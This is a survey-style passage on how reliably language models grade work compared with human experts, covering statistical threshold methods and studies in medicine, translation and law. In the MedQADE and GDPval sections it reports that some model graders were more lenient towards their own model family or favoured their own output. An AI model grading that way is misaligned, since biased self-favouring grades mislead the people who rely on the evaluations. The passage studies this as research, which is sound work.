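### Selective grading with a guarantee

The simplest way to choose a confidence threshold is to take the lowest one that gives acceptable results on a held-out set. This threshold may have done well by luck, so Jung and colleagues developed a method with a statistical guarantee. In their main experiments it uses 500 comparisons with human labels. The user decides how much disagreement with people is acceptable, say 10%, and how often the guarantee may fail, say one time in ten. The method then works as follows:

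1. Start with a high threshold, which only the most confident verdicts pass.
2. Count these verdicts and how many of them disagree with the human label.
3. Calculate the highest true rate of disagreement that is still plausible given those counts, known as an upper confidence bound.
4. If the bound is at most 10%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

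If 200 verdicts pass the threshold, at most 14 (7%) may differ from people's verdicts. If 50 pass, only one may differ. If fewer than 22 pass, the bound is above 10% even when none differ.

For at least nine out of ten sets of labelled items, the model will agree with the human majority on at least 90% of the new items it keeps. This guarantee assumes that the labelled items and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. It holds however well the model grades, because a poor grader keeps fewer items.

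Jung and colleagues used three models in sequence, starting with the cheapest. If Mistral 7B was not confident enough, the item went to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4 Turbo. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different labelled items, and compared the results with taking GPT-4 Turbo's confidence at face value:

| | Summaries | Chatbot Arena | Auto-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required agreement | 90% | 85% | 80% |
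| Items kept | 55.7% | 63.2% | 42.6% |
| Runs that met the requirement | 90.8% | 91.0% | 90.2% |
| Runs that met it with confidence at face value | 42.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% |

*SCOPE* keeps more items by offering a weaker guarantee. If 200 verdicts pass the threshold, 19 may be wrong, compared with 14 under the stricter guarantee. At a limit of 10%, four open models kept 25% to 54% of the items on MT-Bench, 43% to 58% on Chatbot Arena and 59% to 98% on RewardBench. But the limit holds only on average over many sets of labelled items. The average error was 9.7% to 9.9%, so many individual runs probably went over 10%. The stricter guarantee is better for someone who sets a threshold once and uses it for a year.

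When a model is uncertain about a grade, it can look for more evidence before the item goes to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad have the model search the web and grade the item again, then use a second threshold to decide whether to accept the new grade. Their method limits errors measured against known answers to factual questions, not disagreement with human preferences. Their proof of this limit covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the main version of the method tries many pairs and picks the best. They also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

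### Intervals for grades on a scale

For marks on a scale, a technique called conformal prediction turns a single mark into a range. In its simplest form, experts mark n items, and the evaluator lists how far the model's mark was from theirs on each one. To cover a share 1 − α of expert marks, the margin is the k-th smallest distance, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 items and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest distance is 1.2 points, a model's mark of 3.5 becomes a range from 2.3 to 4.7. At least 90% of such ranges will contain the expert's mark if the new items come from the same source as the old ones. If the pass mark is 2, the whole range is a pass, so the model's grade could stand. If the pass mark is 3, the range includes both passing and failing marks, so an expert should decide.

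Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine versions of the technique in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. With GPT-4o mini and the version they considered best, the ranges for SummEval summaries averaged 0.7 points wide for consistency, 0.9 for fluency, 2.0 for relevance and 2.6 for coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most versions initially fell short of the 90% target on reasoning datasets of about 200 items each, probably because there were too few labelled items.

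Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model and dataset. Their ranges for consistency and fluency included almost all five possible marks, while those for relevance included about three. This is probably because they used the simple fixed margin. Human graders gave nearly all the summaries top marks for consistency and fluency, and GPT-4o mini was much harsher, so a range centred on its mark had to be very wide. The version that Sheng and colleagues preferred learns which human marks go with the model's output, so it can correct for harshness. Ranges may therefore be narrow only because human marks hardly vary, even if the model can't tell good work from bad.

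A fixed margin also cannot identify items that are hard to grade. With a margin of 2, every mark of 3 gets the range 1 to 5 and every mark of 5 gets the range 3 to 5. Gupta and Kumar interpret the width of the range as a sign of how hard a text is to grade, but with their method the width depends only on the mark.

Even versions that adapt to the item guarantee coverage only on average. If 80% of essays are easy and 20% are hard, ranges that contain the expert's mark for 97.5% of the easy essays and only 60% of the hard ones would still have 90% coverage overall.

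### When the graded work changes

These guarantees don't hold if the new work differs from the labelled work. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The model still met the required agreement in more than 90% of runs, although at 85% agreement it kept 55% of the items instead of 63%. But the questions and human voters all came from the same website.

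Afrin and Shihab examined larger changes, such as from mathematics to summarization. They fitted an adjustment to the confidence of eight small models on one task and applied it to another. Platt scaling, a common method with two parameters, made the confidence less accurate than no adjustment in 34% of cases. Fitting it to 16 labelled items from the new task instead reduced this to 12%. Temperature scaling, a simpler method with one parameter, made the confidence less accurate in 13% of cases when fitted to the old task and 9% when fitted to the new one.

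They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it. Suppose two new tasks look identical until someone checks the grades, but the model is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. A method would report the same confidence on both, so it would be at least 25 points off on one of them. A new exam question or a new AI system therefore needs some expert labels, including some for items where the model is confident.

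Mou and Wynn (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that an expert's accuracy also changes over time, for instance with fatigue, but that most methods for dividing work between models and experts assume it is constant. Their method uses an expert's recent results to decide whether to give that expert the next item.

### Shared errors and disputed items

Most of these methods guarantee agreement with human graders, not correctness. If the model and the human graders make the same mistakes on the labelled items, those mistakes can lower the threshold, and the model will then grade similar items without expert review. Setting the threshold against known correct answers avoids this, but most expert grading tasks don't have them.

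The experts receive the items on which people agree least. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90% of people chose the majority answer for the items the models kept, but only 82% did for the items they passed on. Suppose the model keeps 60% of the items and matches the majority on 90% of them, while one person grades the rest and matches it on 82%. Overall agreement is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 82% ≈ 87%, which is below the level promised for the model's share. Disputed items may also need several experts and adjudication, so a model that keeps 60% of the items may save less than 60% of the experts' work.

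Lail argues for separating two reasons why a model may be uncertain. It may be unable to predict what experts would say, or it may correctly predict that they would disagree. More labels can reduce the first kind of uncertainty but cannot remove a real disagreement. On sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, choosing which items to label by the estimated first kind of uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty, for the same number of new labels. Choosing the items with the fewest labels so far worked about as well, so the advantage of estimating the first kind is still unproven. The distinction is useful for estimating the range of expert opinion, but someone must still decide which mark to give a student whose essay divides the examiners.

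## Comparisons with experts in health care and language

Many direct comparisons between model graders and experts come from health care and from language tasks such as translation. In nearly all of them, experts and models grade the same work separately, and researchers then compare the grades. This method can show that a model and an expert are interchangeable on that sample, but not which of them is right when they differ.

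In *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, two clinicians and GPT-4.1 all agreed on 66% of 5,105 yes/no judgments about answers to health questions. The counts are consistent with either GPT-4.1 or the clinicians being more accurate. If GPT-4.1 was right only where all three agreed, it was right 66% of the time and the clinicians about 88%. If it was right every time, the clinicians were right only 78.5% of the time.

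### Dietitians, psychologists and lay people

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their own field and explained why. GPT-4 and ten lay people for each field also compared the same pairs of answers. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

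| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 and experts, when told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and lay people, when told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay people more than with experts. Both groups judged the same answers, so a difference in tasks cannot explain this. Szymanski and colleagues suspect training is the cause, since developers mostly tune models on the preferences of lay people. The study is small, though, and its figures appear to count each question once, so one question is worth 4 points. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert therefore changed the result on about one question per field, and the gap between its agreement with lay people and with experts is four or five questions.

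Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found the same tendency in a larger study, which ran 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-graded items. Where people had graded on a scale, every model's grades correlated better with non-experts' grades than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply the stricter criteria of their field.

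However, the experts and non-experts had mostly graded different things. Experts scored translations, for example, while non-experts judged whether a line could belong in a telephone conversation. The experts' tasks may be harder for models. On one set of chatbot conversations that both groups had rated for safety, GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with each, with a kappa of −0.20 against experts and −0.22 against crowd workers.

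All of these models are now out of date. Newer ones have come closer to matching clinicians, but on narrower tasks than judging which of two answers would serve a patient better.

### German medical questions

In *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built MedQADE, a set of 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Each question has one gap to fill, such as the trigger for two thirds of cases of the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome (a previous infection). Five AI models answered every question, producing 19,000 answers to grade. For 80% of the questions, no model gave the reference answer word for word, so a grader had to decide whether a different wording was right.

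Nine physicians each graded answers to 1,000 of 3,800 questions. All nine graded the same 200, and two of them graded each of the other 3,600. A tenth physician also graded the shared questions and settled disagreements on the rest. Graders could mark an answer "correct" or "incorrect", or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The guidelines required precise answers. If the question asked for the universal blood donor, "O negative" was correct and "O" was too vague. Nine models then graded all the answers under the same guidelines.

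The table shows how well some of the graders agreed with the physicians' consensus on the 200 shared questions. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the consensus of the others.

| Grader | Kappa with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Physicians, average | 0.709 |
| Physicians, lowest to highest | 0.60–0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.602 |
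| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 |

The result depends on which measure of agreement between physicians the models are compared with. The average kappa between two individual physicians was 0.61, and by that measure GPT-5.4 Mini would also have looked as good as a physician. Against the fairer figure of 0.709, only Gemini 3 Flash came close. Its 95% interval ran from 0.619 to 0.754, so it could fall short by as much as 0.09. Philipp and colleagues accept that overlapping intervals do not establish equivalence, and they set no margin for a non-inferiority test. They also tested mostly small, cheap models with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better.

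Philipp and colleagues looked for leniency by comparing the models with one another, not with the physicians. Gemma 3 4B accepted 16 percentage points more of its own answers than models from other families did, and 12 points more of the answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5.4 Mini was 7 points more lenient towards GPT-5 Nano than models from other families were. Qwen3-4B was 4 points harsher on its own answers. Philipp and colleagues interpret most of this as favouritism towards a model's own family, but a grader that is lenient with every model would produce the same figures. Distinguishing favouritism from general leniency would require the same comparison for answers from unrelated models.

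Physicians and models differed most clearly in how often they abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models closest to the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 answers. Five others abstained on at most 0.5% of answers. The two smallest models abstained on 4% to 6%, but they did not consistently abstain more on hard questions.

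The title of the study calls this a lack of clinical caution, but part of the gap may simply reflect the physicians' specialties. Eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, while the flashcards prepare students for a general medical examination, so the physicians often had good reason to say that a question was outside their expertise. A model with broad medical knowledge has less reason to do so. Still, Gemini 3 Flash differed from the consensus about as much as a physician did, and its abstentions would not have sent any doubtful grades to a person. A confidence threshold might do so, but the study did not test one.

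### HealthBench and its grader

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests how well AI systems answer health questions. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with positive points for good content and negative points for errors. GPT-4.1 decides whether each answer meets each criterion, so the scores depend on how well GPT-4.1 grades.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe the data that OpenAI used to check this. It contains 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The measure of agreement was macro-F1. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", one calculates

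F1 = 2 × (times both give the verdict) / (times the model gives it + times the physician gives it)

and then averages the two. This gives rare verdicts as much weight as common ones. In the HealthBench data, where the physicians considered 77% of criteria met, a grader that always answered "met" would have a macro-F1 of only 0.435.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. The physicians' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

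The counts in *Position* show where it differed from them:

| | GPT-4.1 says yes | GPT-4.1 says no |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians say yes | 3,175 | 221 |
| Clinicians disagree | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both clinicians say no | 246 | 205 |

When the two clinicians agreed, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict 88% of the time. But its F1 was 0.93 for "yes" and only 0.47 for "no", an average of 0.70. A grader of medical advice has to catch answers that fall short, but GPT-4.1 said yes in 246 (55%) of the 451 cases in which both clinicians said no.

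The check also covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, while HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, most of them specific to one conversation. And 94% of the cases had only two physician graders, so when the two disagreed there was no majority to compare GPT-4.1 with.

Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more, with physicians disagreeing on 28% of cases where the conversation left out something they needed to know, compared with 13% where it was clear. They also disagreed on only 13% of cases where the medical question itself was unsettled. Clearer test questions could therefore raise agreement somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

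Newer graders have done better on similar tasks. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan. Two physicians independently judged an AI answer to each one, and a further review settled their disagreements. Nine grader set-ups scored between 0.795 (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 0.851 (Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model) on a balanced F1 against the settled verdicts. The two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. Qwen3.8-27B scored lower with reasoning switched on, at 0.820 to 0.825.

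This comparison favors the models because it measures them against the settled verdicts but measures the physicians against each other. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria. If they made errors equally often and independently, each was right about 86% of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76), so the best models were roughly level with a single physician. On English HealthBench cases that overlap with the Japanese set, the graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728. All nine graders were stricter than the Japanese physicians, whereas GPT-4.1 had too readily marked criteria as met.

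*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports similar agreement on a much larger set. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, each made 82,500 rubric decisions. The model grader had a macro-F1 of 0.84 against one group and 0.81 against the other.

Researchers also set different standards for accepting a model as a grader. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians and a model graded 159 answers, and the physicians' majority vote set the correct label. The model would pass if it scored no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' own scores or if its 95% interval included their average. Unlike a non-inferiority test, the second condition gets easier to meet as the sample shrinks, because the interval widens.

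A grader can also apply a criterion correctly and still give the wrong grade because the criterion is wrong. One HealthBench case about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, awards points for telling the user to call an emergency number. When Hisada and colleagues only translated the rubric into Japanese, it still required the Brazilian numbers, and none of 54 answers earned the points. With a rubric adapted to Japan, 48 of the same answers earned them because they gave the Japanese number, 119. More than a third of the faults physicians corrected in their review came from HealthBench itself. One rubric both awarded and deducted points for advice to stop a medication. Such faults can go undetected even when graders agree closely on whether answers meet the criteria.

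### Translation quality

Experts have graded translations for longer than they have graded medical chatbots, but translation experts agree with each other less. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with human annotators at Apple and on two public datasets. Under one grading scheme, annotators mark every error and label its type and severity. A formula then calculates the score, counting a major error five times as much as a minor one. Under a simpler scheme, annotators mark the errors and then choose the score themselves.

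With both schemes, Krippendorff's alpha was nearly always below 0.667 for people as well as models. That value is a common threshold for even tentative conclusions. The next table shows how often annotators marked the same errors in German and English translations, measured by F1.

| Errors marked | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
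| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |

The models came close to people on major errors and mistranslations but missed most of the minor errors that people agreed on. Almaghout and colleagues point out that these misses matter more as translation systems improve, because the best systems increasingly differ only in minor errors.

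Results also varied by language and type of text. Under the simpler scheme, Almaghout and colleagues compared 44 combinations of language pair and subject area. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models, agreed with people significantly more closely than people agreed with each other in 8 combinations, and significantly less closely in 20. On Apple's own data, most of the models exceeded human agreement on language pairs without English, but human agreement was especially low there. Almaghout and colleagues warn against taking such results as evidence that models can replace people.

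The models' worst failure was on translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variant. Human graders did this consistently, with an alpha above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate, and the models' agreement with the human graders was negative. The prompt contained the rule, so the models either did not notice the variant or did not apply the rule.

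In other cases, the human grades may have been wrong. For Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human grading barely agreed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that one round was faulty and that models could help find such problems. A model grader can be useful for this even where it cannot replace an expert, although someone still has to check which round was wrong.

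None of the four models is among the strongest now available, and three of them ran with reasoning switched off or set low. A current model might recognise Egyptian Arabic, but human experts would still be a weak standard for judging whether it grades well.

### Facts, completeness, tone and risk

Szymanski and colleagues also asked which answer was better on particular aspects, such as accuracy and clarity. On accuracy, GPT-4 agreed with psychologists 80% of the time and with dietitians 56%. But each figure is based on about ten questions, too few to rank the aspects. The experts' written reasons are more informative. Together with the other studies, they suggest where models grade like experts.

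Models judge facts best when they can check an answer against something definite. Gemini 3 Flash had a reference answer for every German question. In the study by Bavaresco and colleagues, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on whether a response followed its instructions, and its scores for steps in solutions to school mathematics problems correlated at 0.82 with people's. GPT-4 was less dependable without a reference. It did not mention outdated or misleading claims, for instance about carbohydrates and the risk of disease, that led dietitians to reject answers.

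GPT-4 tended to prefer the more detailed answer when judging completeness, and it often treated detail as a form of clarity. Experts valued detail only up to a point. One psychologist preferred a short answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry. A rubric largely removes this difference by listing what an answer should contain. But the physicians who wrote the rubric have then already decided what counts as complete, and the model only has to check whether the answer contains it.

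GPT-4 and the experts were most alike in how they judged tone. Both gave high ratings to encouraging answers and to answers that told people to see a professional. Judging whether a reply suits a particular person's state of mind is harder, and no model passed the alternative annotator test on that question for the replies to queer teenagers.

The evidence that models grade like experts is weakest for judging risk. One dietitian objected that an answer did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few vague symptoms. According to Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4 did not flag such problems. Its explanations mostly repeated the question or the answers, while the experts drew on what they knew about patients.

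Bavaresco and colleagues found no agreement beyond chance on medical safety, with kappas from −0.03 to 0.01 for the six models that usually followed the answer format. This result overstates the models' weakness, because many of them gave explanations instead of verdicts in the medical tasks, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable responses with random labels, which pulls kappa towards zero.

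Newer graders with rubrics avoid refusals of this kind, but a rubric only covers the dangers its writers thought of. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into AI answers to health questions and regrading them, and found that rubric grading can miss invented medical claims. A physician who reads the whole answer can object to a dangerous sentence that no criterion mentions, while a model that checks one criterion at a time has no place to record it.

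## Comparisons with experts in law and professional work

Legal analyses and business reports take longer to grade than single facts or translated sentences, and experts often give them very different marks. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on the German scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average, and only 42% of marks were within a point of the exam's average.

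### German case solutions

BenGER tests AI systems on German exam cases. The candidate must name the legal rule that might apply, define its elements, apply each element to the facts and state the result. Marks depend mostly on the reasoning, so a correct result alone earns few points.

To check their model grader, Nagl and colleagues took three solutions to each of 15 new cases. A person working without AI wrote one, a person with AI help wrote another, and an AI system wrote the third. Five reviewers shared the grading, with three assigned to each solution, and didn't know who or what had written it. They used a rubric with ten criteria and a pass mark of 50 out of 100 points. GPT-5.4 Mini graded the same solutions with the same rubric. In the table, "human-written" includes the solutions written with AI help.

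| GPT-5.4 Mini compared with the reviewers' average | 30 human-written | 15 AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average distance, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |

A distance of 10.8 points is large on a scale where 50 is a pass, but the reviewers' own highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. If their marks are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would be about 13 points from the average of the other three. By that measure, GPT-5.4 Mini was slightly closer than a typical reviewer on human-written work and about as close on AI-written work.

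Nagl and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model's grades match the other graders' nearly as closely as each person's do. With a margin of 0.15, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and passed, while the other four models failed. All six models failed on AI-written solutions, where GPT-5.4 Mini beat none of the reviewers.

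A second version of the test used the grade of a single expert, the person who wrote the case, as the reference. It checked whether the model or a reviewer came closer to that grade, with a margin of 0.2. GPT-5.4 Mini again beat three of the five reviewers on human-written work and none on AI-written work.

Each reviewer graded only 7 to 11 of the AI-written solutions, far fewer than the 50 to 100 items that Calderon and colleagues recommend. With seven solutions, even a model that came closer every time would have a p-value of 0.008, above the strictest corrected threshold of 0.004. In the test against the other reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7 came closer more often than three of the five reviewers on AI-written work, but only one of those results counted as a win. The evidence against GPT-5.4 Mini was clearer, since one reviewer came closer than it did on 10 of 11 solutions. The passes are just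 as uncertain, because no model's 95% interval for the share of reviewers it beat was entirely above one half.

### Why a grader may do worse on AI-written work

The drop in agreement does not seem to come from the reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.69 for AI-written solutions, 0.71 for solutions people wrote without AI, and 0.46 for solutions people wrote with AI help.

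A more likely explanation is that structure and fluency are better signs of legal understanding in students' work than in AI systems' work. A student who misunderstands the law will often also write a muddled solution, so a grader that relies partly on these signs can still mark students fairly well. But AI systems can produce a tidy solution with poor legal content. Nagl and colleagues found that weaker systems often wrote well-formed solutions that argued from the wrong legal rules, and stronger ones sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words with little depth or application to the facts. This analysis was based on GPT-5.4 Mini's own marks, so the model did detect many such cases, but nobody knows how many it missed.

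The reference solution may also mislead a grader. According to Nagl and colleagues, some of the disagreement concerned solutions that reached a result by a different route from the reference. The correlation between GPT-5.4 Mini and the reviewers on whether the result was correct was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for AI-written ones.

Some models were also more lenient towards AI-written work. The table shows how far their marks were above the reviewers' average.

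| Grader | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Subtracting 6.8 points from all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks, to correct for its measured leniency on student work, would still leave its marks for AI-written solutions about 11 points too high. A grader of AI answers therefore has to be checked on AI answers, even if it has already done well on answers from people.

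The six graders largely agreed on which AI systems were better. Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 systems with GPT-5.4 Mini and then with each of the other five graders, whose rankings correlated with GPT-5.4 Mini's at 0.92 to 0.97. But the share of solutions that passed ranged from 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the grader to 88% with Qwen3.5-397B, so whether the systems seemed good enough depended on the grader. The questions on Colombian law showed the same pattern.

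### The Thai bar examination

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes the mock Thai bar examination on which three examiners split and no model agreed with the minority. In the first phase, 42 law students and practitioners and 8 AI models each answered three questions. Each examiner marked one question for all 50 candidates, without knowing that some were AI models. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0, so the answers were not all obviously good or all obviously bad.

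In the second phase, all three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers, five per question. Every grader received only the question, the official grading regulation, the gold answer and the candidate's answer, so differences between their marks could not come from different materials. The examiners had not discussed their standards beforehand.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners and for three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). A negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce.

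| Answers | Examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Questions 1 and 3 together | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All three questions | 0.36 | 0.77 |

On the overall figures, the models appear about twice as consistent as the examiners, but nearly all of the difference comes from three answers to question 2. These answers reached the correct conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The regulation awards 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but it doesn't cover missing citations. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. All three models identified the missing section and gave 5.5 to 7.

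The examiners' overall alpha of 0.36 is misleading because they were much less reliable on some answers than on others. On the other 12 answers their alpha was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the models. A researcher who took 0.36 as the standard for the whole exam might accept a model that graded the ordinary answers badly. The figure could also lead a researcher to train the examiners, when adding a rule on missing citations would help more. It is also imprecise because it is based on only 15 answers, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.71.

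The models' stability also depends on which models are on the panel. Among the 22 that scored in or near the majority's range on the disputed answers, alpha across all 15 answers was only 0.56. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every answer either 3.5 or 7.5.

GPT-5.4 Mini, which had done well on human-written German solutions, was one of the worst graders in the Thai study. Its marks correlated at −0.28, −0.21 and 0.28 with those of the three examiners. It tended to give high marks to any answer with the correct conclusion, even when it described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its explanation. The German rubric may have prevented this by giving the result only 20 of the 100 points and making the model mark the other criteria separately. The two studies also differ in language, law and prompt, so the cause is uncertain, but a good result on one country's law exams does not guarantee a good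 result on another's.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues argue that exam results are a poor guide to choosing a grader. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest exam score of the eight models, 8 out of 30, but leaned most strongly towards the majority of examiners. However, their measure subtracts a model's correlation with the minority examiner, so a model scores worse for agreeing with that examiner. If one instead averages each model's correlations with all three examiners, the three models with the highest exam scores are also the three best graders: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.68), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.64) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.57). Eight models are too few to establish whether exam results predict grading ability.

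### Contracts professors and their model grader

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors from 14 US law schools compared short answers to 40 contract law questions typical of those first-year students ask after class. Each professor had answered ten questions written by others, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, had answered all 40. The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student, and could not declare a tie.

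The AI answers won 75.33% of the comparisons with professors' answers. Each of the 16 professors preferred the AI answers in at least 56% of cases. Professors marked 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

The professors were asked to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to do no research, so the study compares AI answers with quick replies rather than professors' best work. Longer answers won more often, although Salinas and colleagues had told the AI systems to roughly match the length of the professors' answers. Length and other stylistic features did not fully explain the AI systems' lead.

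Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors applied a shared professional standard, but the agreement between judges is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In comparisons between Gemini and a professor, two judges agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on recalling cases or statutes, and 65% on both hypothetical cases and legal doctrine. Gemini won 76% of these comparisons. Two people who each picked Gemini 76% of the time without reading the answers would agree on 0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 63%. Agreement was well above this only on policy questions. Salinas and colleagues use a lower baseline, the smallest agreement possible given the vote counts, so observed agreement could never fall below it. Their better evidence is that professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's if other professors had also rated that colleague highly.

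To rank more AI systems without asking the professors for thousands of further judgements, Salinas and colleagues turned to a model grader, Llama 4 Maverick. They validated it on the 754 pairs of answers that the professors had judged, with about four votes per pair:

1. Take one professor and the pairs that this professor judged.
2. Find the majority choice of the other professors on each pair, leaving out ties.
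3. Calculate how often the professor matched that majority.
4. Calculate how often the model matched it on the same pairs.
5. Repeat for all 16 professors.

The model matched the majority about as often as the best-aligned professor did, and more often than most professors did. This comparison is fairer than the one in the MT-Bench study because it measures the professors and the model against the same majority.

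The model then judged 42,652 new pairs, including answers from systems released after the professors had finished. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI system beat the professors on average.

That last result is better supported than the order of the AI systems. The validation covered only answers by professors and the two Google systems. Because AI answers won three quarters of the votes against professors, a grader that simply preferred AI answers would match the majority most of the time. It could still be poor at telling two good AI answers apart, which it must do to rank Claude Opus 4.7 above GPT-5.4. Salinas and colleagues are also cautious about the order of closely ranked systems. A small set of new professor votes on pairs of recent AI answers would test that order directly.

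### Work from 44 occupations

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extends expert comparison to reports, spreadsheets, slide decks and other work from 44 occupations. Its 1,320 tasks take a professional seven hours on average. People with experience in the occupation compare unlabelled work by AI systems and professionals. Each comparison takes them more than an hour on average, so there is a strong incentive to automate the grading.

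For the 220 public tasks, OpenAI trained an experimental grader, based on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, to compare pieces of work as industry experts do. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. In these figures, two graders get full credit for agreement when they choose the same piece of work, half credit when only one of them declares a tie, and none when they choose different pieces.

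Flipping a coin would score 50% on this measure. The grader scored 15.7 points above that and the experts 20.8 points above it, so the five-point gap between them is about a quarter of the experts' advantage over chance.

The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models, which are the ones OpenAI most needs to assess. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own output. The difficulty of the comparisons probably contributes too, because the grader agreed most with experts, and experts with each other, on work by weaker models, which is easier to tell from a professional's. But difficulty alone would not explain why the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement on systems from other companies.

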